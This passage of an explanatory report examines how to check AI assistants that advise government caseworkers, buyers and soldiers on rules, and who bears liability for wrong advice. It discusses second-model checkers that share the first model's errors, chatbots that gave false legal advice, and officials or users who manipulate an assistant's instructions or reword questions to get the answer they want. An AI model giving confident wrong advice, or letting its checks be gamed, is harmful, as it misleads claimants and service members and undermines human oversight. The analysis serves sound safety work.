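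By September 2026, i.AI's page *Building better frontline services* said that Caddy "routes responses for human checks when needed". The stated policy had therefore changed from checking every answer to checking some, though i.AI does not give a reason or say how much daily practice has changed. The shortage of supervisors is the most likely explanation, because every new office adds answers to check. More than 40 offices were using Caddy by then, and over 70 were waiting for it.

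The page also does not specify who decides when a check is needed. If the adviser decides, a non-expert has to recognise a doubtful answer, which the caseworkers mostly failed to do. Letting the software decide makes the system's safety depend on how well a model can assess its own answers.

### Answers and calculations that experts check beforehand

Experts can also check answers before anyone asks. In 2025, the Caddy team aimed to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor, and that might later go straight to clients. In such a system, a specialist approves an answer once, and the software stores it with its question. When someone asks a new question, the software finds the closest stored one and shows the approved answer unchanged. An answer that takes a lawyer five minutes to check could then serve hundreds of sergeants, and it would also be available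 on a laptop with no network.

The weak point of stored answers is that the assistant may choose one that doesn't fit the user's situation. A sergeant who asks about a coffee maker may get an accurate answer about coffee makers for staff when the machine is for a clinic waiting room. Emma, the immigration chatbot, left out the warning about citizenship even though it used text that officials had written in advance. Each stored answer should therefore list the conditions under which it applies, so that the assistant can ask who will use the coffee maker before showing an answer. Each also needs an expiry date and someone to review it when the rule changes.

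#### Rules written as code

Some rules are exact enough to write as a computer program, an approach called rules as code. A program for SNAP's medical deduction would take the claimant's age, disability status and unreimbursed costs, and return the amount of the deduction. It would return $25 for the 67-year-old's taxis and prescriptions.

A program that calculates the deduction can check a language model's work. If the model's draft says that the claimant may deduct $60 and the program gets a different figure, the office can detect the mistake automatically and hold the answer back. The model can also leave the calculation to the program. GOV.UK Chat does something similar when it sends people to official tools, and *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* lists the maternity pay calculator and the benefits eligibility checker among them.

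A program can also run on every case file, even if no one asks a question. That could help a caseworker who has forgotten that the medical deduction exists, provided the file contains the claimant's age and receipts.

But the program is only as good as the facts it receives and the interpretation its authors chose. The US tax agency's question-and-answer tool follows fixed steps, and it misled the swimmer's parents because nobody had included a question about injuries. An omission like that affects everyone in the same position. Specialists can look for such gaps by running the program on old cases, but they will find only the exceptions those cases contain. Many military questions are also hard to code. A program could show whose approval a mortar strike on a food store needs, if the order sets that out by type of target, but it cannot calculate whether the harm to a village would be excessive,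 because the law sets no numerical limit.

### Quoting the rule word for word

When no expert has checked an answer, users can at least compare it with the rule, provided the rule is quoted accurately. Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* describes a simple way to ensure this. After the model writes its summary, it lists the numbers of the paragraphs it used. Ordinary software then copies those paragraphs from the source and displays them under the summary with a link, so the model cannot invent a quotation.

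An AI that quotes rules accurately can still pick the wrong paragraph, or leave out an exception on the next page. An accurate quotation is also no help if the order has been cancelled.

Quotations and links also help only if people read them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment, run in March 2024 with 303 people, on how citations affect trust. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's answers. The answers carried no citations, one or five, depending on the group. Some groups got relevant links, while others got random links taken from other people's questions.

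Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the links were random, but they trusted random links less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They checked the links on only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 per cent. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but it is unclear whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already had doubts.

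The researchers added the links after ChatGPT had written its answers, so the citations in this experiment could raise trust but not accuracy. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports better accuracy after the team rewrote the assistant's instructions, including by telling it to rely only on official guidance. That instruction was one of several simultaneous changes, and the benefit of citations alone is unknown. The caseworker experiment used suggestions without citations, so it cannot show whether a quoted rule would have helped people catch the wrong suggestions.

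A caseworker deciding a family's benefits may check more often than a paid volunteer with an idle question. Still, a 10 per cent checking rate is worrying for any system that relies on users to check its answers. The official record for a 2025 test of the Government Digital Service's GOV.UK Chat lists only one form of human review for individual answers, which is users reading the linked pages. An agency could require staff to record the paragraph that supports their decision, as federal hiring policy does with source documents, so that they would at least have to open the source.

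### Declining to answer

An assistant can also reduce mistakes by abstaining on questions it would probably get wrong. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes four situations in which a model should do so, and all of them come up in advice about rules:

- The model does not have the answer, as when the text on Georgia's certification period was missing from the Georgetown collection.
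- The question leaves out something important, such as who the coffee maker is for.
- The question has no single objective answer. Whether the harm to a village would be excessive is an example.
- The answer may have changed, as it did when the brigade issued a new order on Tuesday.

Even strong reasoning models often answer when they should abstain, according to *EARS* (2026), and *PhantomBench* (2026) adds that training models to reason made the problem worse. Both papers cite AbstentionBench, a test from 2025, so the newest models may do better. In August 2026, however, *Twin Worlds* (2026) still described reliable abstention as difficult, because developers mainly train models to score well on benchmarks and not to recognise their own limits. But *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* reports that rewarding models for efficient reasoning made them better at abstaining when a task left out necessary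 information.

Developers can set rules for when a system answers, instead of relying entirely on the model's estimate of what it knows. GOV.UK Chat first classifies each message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer, and then chooses from a fixed set of responses. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026), the system does not attempt to give advice. When the guidance covers only part of a question, the system gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant page.

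#### What abstention is worth

Suppose staff ask an assistant 1,000 questions, and it would get 100 wrong if it answered them all. Its developers set it to abstain on 15 per cent, or 150 questions. The benefit depends on which 150 it leaves unanswered.

| Which questions it declines | Mistakes withheld | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers still given | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
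| Random ones | 15 | 135 | 85 | 90% |
| Well-aimed ones, catching 70% of the mistakes | 70 | 80 | 30 | 96.5% |
| Perfectly aimed ones | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

An assistant that declines questions at random is just as unreliable on the ones it answers, and it is less useful because it answers fewer. Declining the questions it is most likely to get wrong removes most of the wrong answers, but at this setting even a perfect system withholds 50 right ones.

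Passing declined questions to a person is called escalation. If a lawyer spends five minutes on each of the 150 declined questions, the work takes 12.5 hours, compared with about 83 hours for checking all 1,000. A lawyer who gets 95 per cent of the 150 right would bring the total in the well-aimed case to about 962 right answers out of 1,000.

When users have nobody to escalate to, however, abstention can reduce the number of right answers. Suppose users work out the declined questions alone and get half of them right, about as the caseworkers did without help. In the well-aimed case they would get 895 answers right, compared with 900 if they followed an assistant that never abstained. Abstention would raise the total only if the assistant declined more than 75 of the 100 questions it would otherwise get wrong. The declined questions are probably harder than average, so users would probably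 get fewer than half of them right.

A platoon can still benefit when the device declines to answer, because some mistakes do far more harm than others and a lieutenant who gets no answer may choose the more cautious option. But the device has to decline the right questions, and the card-sized computer in the offline study often failed to do this when its documents covered the topic but didn't contain the answer.

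### Asking a second model

A second model can check the first one's answers in seconds and at almost no cost. GOV.UK Chat already uses another model to check each draft for unwanted advice and problems of tone or quality before the user sees it. The Pentagon also promotes its three chatbots as a source of second and third opinions.

Checking one model's advice against another's is useful only if the two models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as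 Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors between two different kinds of AI judge, and using each company's more advanced version did not remove them.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain how much this matters. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model wrongly accepts, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

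*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept only 1 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about the level the researchers measured in written answers, both accept 3.25 per cent. In this example, the second model still catches most of the first one's mistakes, but it misses more than three times as many as it would if the errors were independent.

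Gorbett and colleagues had 15 downloadable models from five families judge the same claims. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Half of all the claims in the test were false, because the researchers matched each false claim with a true opposite. The share of accepted claims that are false would be lower for an assistant that is usually right.

A common remedy is to use a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by reading the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed. It fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one reading method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. An agency should therefore choose a checker mainly for its accuracy.

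The study also suggests a check that needs no expert and no answer key. Software puts two separate questions to each model: whether the claimant may deduct the taxi fares, and whether the claimant may not. If a model answers yes to both, one of its answers must be wrong. For written answers, such contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both models had accepted. In the remaining cases, the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, and the check cannot distinguish these consistent mistakes from correct answers.

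Disagreement between two AI models is a good reason to escalate a question, but their agreement is only modest evidence that the answer is right. That evidence is even weaker when both models used the same outdated order.

### Reviewing answers afterwards

When nobody qualified can check an answer in time, someone can still check it later if the system keeps a log. GOV.UK Chat stores questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months. Automatic monitoring flags possible problems for human review, and during the pilots the Government Digital Service also scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. Caddy's developers use a dashboard of advisers' questions to find out which subjects advisers know least about.

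Nava lets caseworkers rate each answer and add a comment, for example that a policy is out of date. This takes little effort, but it catches only the mistakes that users notice. Reviewers also need a fairly large random sample of answers. If 1 answer in 100 contains a serious mistake, a sample of 50 has only about a 39 per cent chance of including one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39), while a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. In a benefits office, the sample should include plenty of refusals.

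A log is most useful when it records which version of the rules the assistant used and which case the answer affected. The office can then find everyone who received the same wrong answer and pay them what they are owed. Reviewers cannot undo a mortar strike, but they can correct the device before the next patrol. An army would also have to protect the logs, since an enemy who captured a laptop full of questions about a grain store would learn what the platoon was planning.

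### Matching the checks to the missing expert

The supply sergeant has the widest choice of checks, because the network works and only the lawyer is missing. Approved answers can cover the common purchases, and a lawyer at another base can take the questions that the assistant declines. Someone can review a sample of the other answers at the end of the month. This arrangement fails if every base is short of lawyers, because the escalated questions will wait, as questions did at Citizens Advice.

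Coded rules that run on every file are the most promising check for the caseworker, who can consult a specialist but has too many programmes to remember. The other methods begin only when someone asks a question. The specialist can handle the cases the program flags and later review a sample of refusals. Coded rules still miss anything the claimant never mentioned, such as taxi receipts kept at home.

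A platoon without communications cannot refer questions to anyone higher up, but it can carry approved answers, coded rules and quoted text, and its assistant can decline to answer. A second model would use scarce memory and battery power and might well share the first one's mistakes. Everything on the device also depends on what headquarters knew at the last update.

None of these methods covers an urgent, irreversible judgement that a unit must make while out of contact, in a situation nobody foresaw. At the grain store, the lieutenant must weigh the danger from the observers against the harm to the village, and nobody can check that judgement before the platoon fires.

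## Who answers for wrong advice

If a lieutenant follows an AI assistant's wrong advice and fires on a grain store, the lieutenant and the commanders above them will usually have to answer for it. Some official advice protects the person who follows it, but Congress and the agencies tied that protection to advice from particular human advisers, so an assistant's answer would not normally qualify.

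### Advice that protects the person who follows it

Suppose a vendor offers to buy lunch for a Peace Corps employee who purchases office supplies and has just watched the vendor's sales presentation. Federal ethics rules usually allow gifts worth $20 or less. But *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch*, the text of those rules on eCFR, includes this as an example in which the employee should probably decline anyway, because the lunch might look like an attempt to influence a purchase.

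An employee who is unsure about the ethics rules can ask an agency ethics official. If the employee discloses all relevant circumstances and follows the advice in good faith, the agency will not discipline the employee for breaking those rules, even if the advice was wrong. The employee could still face prosecution if the conduct was also a crime, although the Justice Department may take the advice into account. The conversation is not privileged, and the ethics official must report any information about federal crimes.

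An AI assistant does not fit this rule well. The definition of "agency ethics official" covers the designated official, the deputies and others to whom the agency has delegated authority, and does not mention software. Full disclosure is also harder with an assistant. An employee might type "May I accept an $18 lunch?" without mentioning the sales presentation, and the assistant could reply with a correct statement of the $20 rule.

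The regulations also warn employees not to rely on any "description or synopsis" of a statute, which is what an assistant usually provides. The Office of Government Ethics said on an archived page, *Education Resources for Federal Employees*, that its own guides do not replace an ethics official's advice. The protection covers officers but not enlisted members, so the lieutenant could use it for an ethics question, but the supply sergeant would need a similar rule from their own service.

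#### Payments

The law on public money is harsher. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* makes an official who certifies a payment responsible for its legality and requires the official to repay the government if the law prohibited it. Training material from the US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service describes this liability as "automatic". For a unit card, whoever certifies the monthly bill is normally at risk, not the sergeant who bought the coffee maker. In *Clarence Maddox* (2006), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, had to decide whether to relieve an official of liability for improper payments for something as ordinary as bottled water.

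A certifying officer can ask for a decision before paying. The Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, must then issue one, and GAO's *Responsibilities and Liabilities of Certifying Officers* (1975) calls following it the officer's "only complete protection". An officer who paid without asking can seek relief afterwards on either of two grounds:

- The officer relied on official records and could not have discovered the correct information by reasonable inquiry.
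- The officer acted in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received value for its money.

Even human advisers disagree about whose advice protects an officer. *Comptroller General's Authority to Relieve Disbursing and Certifying Officials From Liability* (1991), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues that the Comptroller General works for Congress and so cannot release executive officials from liability. It proposes that the department's staff ask their own general counsel instead, and that the department promise not to sue anyone who receives a favourable opinion. The GAO, which the Comptroller General heads, still claims the power. An AI assistant with only one side's documents could confidently give an answer that the other side rejects.

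An assistant could still help the officer find the right office. The GAO's *Functions Transferred to the Executive Branch* explains that a Defense Department office has settled military pay claims since the mid-1990s, while the GAO still rules on whether appropriated funds are available for a purchase.

But asking an assistant might weaken the officer's position. The GAO judges good faith by whether the officer was in doubt and, if so, requested a decision. An officer who asks an assistant whether a payment is legal leaves a record of that doubt. If the officer then pays without asking the GAO, the record could count against a later request for relief.

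An agency could offer some protection by promising not to discipline staff who give the assistant all the relevant facts and follow its answer in good faith. The promise would best suit answers that a specialist approved in advance, because staff would then be relying on an official's advice that the software only delivers. It would also give the agency a reason to test the assistant, since the agency would bear more of the consequences of wrong answers. The agency would need a safeguard against people who reword a question, or try all three chatbots on GenAI.mil, until they get the answer they want. An agency's promise could not rule out criminal charges, and Congress would have to change the rule on repayment.

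### Why wrong advice rarely binds the government

When a caseworker passes on an assistant's mistake, the claimant may bear the loss. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told a woman that she did not qualify for a benefit. Under the agency's handbook, staff were supposed to recommend a written application to anyone who was uncertain, but the employee did not. The woman later applied and asked for the payments she would have received if she had applied at the interview. The U.S. Supreme Court refused, because the law required a written application and the handbook "has no legal force".

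Charles Richmond, a retired Navy employee who drew a disability pension, asked the Navy twice how much he could earn from other work. According to a filing by the Department of Justice, staff gave him the same outdated rule both times, along with an official letter that had been correct when the government published it in 1981. Congress had since changed the rule. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986, which was too much under the new rule, so he lost six months of payments.

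The claimant lost in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1990. The Court held that only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury, so a government employee's wrong advice cannot create a right to one. Justice Kennedy, writing for the Court, also predicted that the government would give the public less information if wrong advice were binding. An agency could make the same argument about a chatbot with some justification, because switching it off would be the easiest way to avoid paying for its mistakes.

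The claimant would probably fare no better if the government had bought the assistant from a company. In 1984, the U.S. Supreme Court let the government recover money from a health-care provider that had followed wrong advice from Travelers, an insurance company acting as the government's agent.

Congress can lessen the consequences of wrong advice. Social Security law now treats some people who didn't apply because an employee misinformed them as having applied on the day they were misinformed. The provision refers to officers and employees, so it is unclear whether a chatbot's mistake would count.

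Private companies have less protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly said the passenger could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. New York City's chatbot for businesses made more serious mistakes. In 2024, the news organisation The Markup found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. An employer who followed that advice would still have owed the workers their money.

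### Orders, mistakes of law and commanders

Criminal law excuses mistakes about facts more readily than mistakes about the law. A lieutenant who honestly and reasonably believes that a building is empty generally commits no crime by firing on it, even if a family has just moved in. A lieutenant who knows about the family but thinks the law allows an attack on them normally cannot use that mistake as a defence. An assistant's wrong answer about who is in the building could therefore help the lieutenant's defence, but a wrong answer about the law probably would not.

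Courts make some allowance for unclear rules. In 1921, a German court convicted two submarine officers over an attack on lifeboats from the *Llandovery Castle*, a hospital ship. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* quotes the judges' remark that many rules of international law are ambiguous and that people at war often decide "on very insufficient material". That did not help the officers, because the rule against killing shipwrecked people was simple and universally known. By the same reasoning, a court would have more reason to excuse an honest mistake by the lieutenant at the grain store, because the rule there leaves so much to judgement.

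US military law accepts obedience to orders as a defence unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. This defence failed for Lieutenant William Calley, who took part in the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, although he claimed not to know the laws of war.

Service members must refuse clearly illegal orders, but they do not have to examine every order for doubtful points of law. They may presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge that it is not. Disobeying a lawful order is an offence.

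Even a president's instructions may not protect an officer from liability, and advice from a chatbot would be a weaker excuse. *Command and Consequence* (Russell, 2026) cites *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 case in which the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship under presidential instructions that went further than the statute.

Giving soldiers an assistant might raise what courts expect of them. In 1945, a British military court tried the crew of a German submarine for killing survivors of the *Peleus*, a Greek ship. The court's legal adviser acknowledged that no soldier can "carry with him a library of international law", but thought this killing was obviously unlawful without one. Prosecutors could argue that a platoon with an offline assistant does carry such a library, so its officers should have known more. However, the usual test is what an ordinary person would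 understand, which doesn't depend on having an assistant. The argument would be stronger against an officer who had seen the correct rule on the screen and ignored it.

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they are criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

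US military doctrine also holds commanders accountable more broadly, whether or not they are guilty of an offense. Baker, Altenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*, write that commanders answer for everything their units do or fail to do, regardless of legal advice. This is usually summarized as "JAGs advise; commanders decide". A company commander who issues an AI assistant therefore remains fully responsible for what the unit does. If patrols report that the assistant has approved attacks on protected buildings and the commander leaves it in use, those reports could later show that the commander had reason to know what would happen.

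### The boat-strike answer

According to Wilkins, within minutes of GenAI.mil's launch in December 2025, someone asked it about a strike on survivors at sea. An anonymous user posted the exchange on a Reddit forum about the Air Force. Straight Arrow News, an American news site, reported it first, and later accounts credit that report.

The user described a commander who orders a missile strike on a boat suspected of carrying drugs, then orders a second missile to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The user asked whether any of this violated Defense Department policy. GenAI.mil answered that several of the actions clearly did, and that a service member would have to disobey the order to kill the survivors. Straight Arrow News then found a military source who had received a similar answer.

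This was close to a lookup question, because the *Law of War Manual* uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order, and the user had supplied the decisive fact. Above the Law's *Pentagon Unveils New GenAI Platform* notes that such rules are kept simple so that the lowest-ranked soldier can follow them. Published commentary may also have influenced the reply, since a similar real attack had been in the news since late November and the platform can check its answers against Google Search.

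The commander in that attack, on 2 September 2025, consulted a lawyer. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025), Admiral Frank Bradley spoke to his command's senior judge advocate before ordering a second strike, which killed two survivors about 45 minutes after the first. A lawmaker who described a classified briefing said that, according to Bradley, the lawyer had called the second strike lawful. If so, the lawyer and the chatbot gave opposite answers to much the same question.

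Politicians also disagreed about the strike. Defense One (2025) reports that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, called it "entirely lawful", while Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, was "deeply disturbed" by the video. An official familiar with Bradley's thinking told The Intercept that the admiral had not seen the survivors' waving with both arms as a surrender. The legal experts writing for Just Security think the order was clearly unlawful if the reported facts are right.

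They also argue that the United States was not in an armed conflict with drug traffickers, so human rights law, which is stricter, applied instead of the law of armed conflict. GenAI.mil's answer cited the law of armed conflict, so in their view it reached the right conclusion about the survivors but relied partly on the wrong body of law.

#### What such an answer obliges a service member to do

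An assistant's answer creates no legal duty by itself. A service member must refuse a clearly illegal order regardless of the assistant's answer, and may face charges for refusing a lawful order that the assistant wrongly called illegal.

The difficult orders are those that are not obviously illegal. A US Navy handbook tells personnel to raise questions through the proper channels and consult the command's legal adviser. A warning from an AI assistant is a good reason to do that. Whether it is also a good reason to refuse the order depends partly on how common unlawful orders are.

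Suppose 10 of 10,000 orders are unlawful, and the assistant flags 95 per cent of the unlawful orders and 2 per cent of the lawful ones. It would flag about 10 unlawful orders and 200 lawful ones, so only about 5 per cent of flagged orders would be unlawful. But soldiers would mostly ask about orders that already seem wrong. If one in five of those is unlawful, the share of flagged orders that are unlawful rises to about 92 per cent (0.19 / (0.19 + 0.016)).

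A platoon cut off from expert advice can still ask the officer who gave the order to explain or reconsider it. An AI's warning that the order is illegal could also matter in court. No rule settles whether the warning would count as specific knowledge of illegality, but a soldier who read "unambiguously illegal" on the screen and obeyed anyway would find it harder to claim ignorance.

### How an assistant differs from a judge advocate

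#### Independence

Federal law forbids anyone in the Defense Department from interfering with the independent legal advice of the Judge Advocates General, the services' most senior lawyers. According to Baker and colleagues, judge advocates must also give independent advice to commanders and their staffs.

These protections have limits. In February 2025, Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. A group of former military lawyers quoted by Common Dreams believes the firings prepared the way for the boat strikes. In *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?*, Maurer (2025) thought that judge advocates would probably have advised against the September attack. Todd Huntley, a former Navy judge advocate, told The Intercept that a lawyer whom the commander sees as always saying no would typically be reassigned.

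No comparable law protects an assistant's answers. The supplier can change them by retraining the model, and the agency can do so by switching models, editing the standing instructions or removing a document from the collection. An official who wanted a more permissive answer about survivors at sea might only need to add one line to the instructions. Every user could get the new answer the same day, and the public would be much less likely to notice than if the official had fired a general.

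Moving control from the supplier to the military does not solve this problem. An analysis from Fudan University suggests that this reduces the chance that a supplier could veto a mission, but also makes the supplier's published principles harder to verify in classified settings. An agency could make interference more visible by recording every change and having a judge advocate approve those that affect legal answers.

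#### Confidentiality and professional discipline

Military lawyers must protect information about their clients. DeLaCerda warns that a model approved for sensitive government data may still expose it. Other people in the department might be able to see earlier prompts, or the model might learn from those prompts and repeat the information to someone else. This is especially risky in military justice, because prosecutors and defence lawyers for the same case belong to the same corps. DeLaCerda wants access controls that limit each user's information to people who need it.

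What a soldier tells a judge advocate may not be private. A lawyer who advises a commander normally represents the service, while a defence lawyer represents the accused. The soldier can ask whom the lawyer represents before saying anything incriminating. Someone who types "Was it legal to fire on that truck yesterday?" into an official chatbot may create evidence for an investigator. Users who fear this will leave out facts, which makes the advice worse.

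Judge advocates also need a licence to practise law, and the authority that issued it can suspend them or end their careers for serious misconduct. A model has no such licence, and although an agency can withdraw the model from use, any deterrent has to work on the people who build and run it.

### Dividing the blame

The user is the easiest person to blame, because the user's name is on the document or the order. *Generative AI at the DoW*, an article by Tully Rinckey, a law firm that defends service members, warns users of GenAI.mil that "there is no AI defense in the courtroom". The firm somewhat overstates the risk by suggesting that users are liable for any false official statement the tool produces. That offence requires the person to know the statement is false and intend to deceive, so an honest user who repeats a fact the tool invented should have a defence. But negligence in performing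 a duty can be an offence, and a user who ignored the platform's reminder to double-check its answers would be more exposed to that charge.

A fairer division would consider who could have prevented the mistake:

| What went wrong | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The sergeant did not mention that the coffee maker was for a clinic waiting room. | The sergeant, if the assistant asked. Otherwise the agency, which could have made it ask. |
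| The platoon left with old rules although an update was available. | The commander responsible for preparing the unit. |
| The collection lacked the local supplement. | The agency office that maintains the collection. |
| The model received the whole rule but left out its exception. | The supplier, and also the agency if proper testing would have revealed the fault. |
| The assistant gave a verdict on the grain store, and the lieutenant followed it. | The agency that allowed such verdicts. The lieutenant and the commander still answer for the attack. |

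The law described above would still apply under this division. A certifying officer would still owe the money, for example, and whether the agency could recover it from the supplier would depend largely on their contract.

Critics fear that when so many people share duties, nobody is responsible. The user could say they followed the official tool, the commander that they trusted the agency's testing, the agency that it told users to double-check, and the supplier that it did not choose the documents. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) discusses a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in which AI reportedly played a part. It argues that asking only whether the AI made a mistake is too narrow, because AI changes the conditions in which people make legal judgements and can make existing failures routine. An investigation that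 looks only for the person who carried out the strike, or only for a software fault, could miss these effects.

Commanders must still limit civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use, as ABC 17 News explains. The gap in accountability is mostly in criminal law, which usually requires more than an honest mistake for a conviction, and it existed before AI. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people, but none of them faced criminal charges. An AI assistant could widen the gap by making it easier to claim an honest mistake.

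The main reply is that software can leave a better record than a conversation. Khachatryan proposes in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* that each system's logs identify the people responsible at every stage, from data collection to field use. Investigators could then trace a fault to its source years later. In the boat strike, for example, the public still does not know exactly what the judge advocate told Bradley, but an assistant's log would contain its exact words.

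A log that records only questions and answers does not explain why the assistant gave an answer. It also implicates the user rather than the employee who forgot to load the local supplement. Khachatryan's proposal would correct this, provided the agency also keeps records of its own decisions. Outsiders would still need access to the records. Reed, who was still asking for the chat logs, audio and unedited video in December 2025, complained that the Pentagon had left the two survivors out of its briefings for months.
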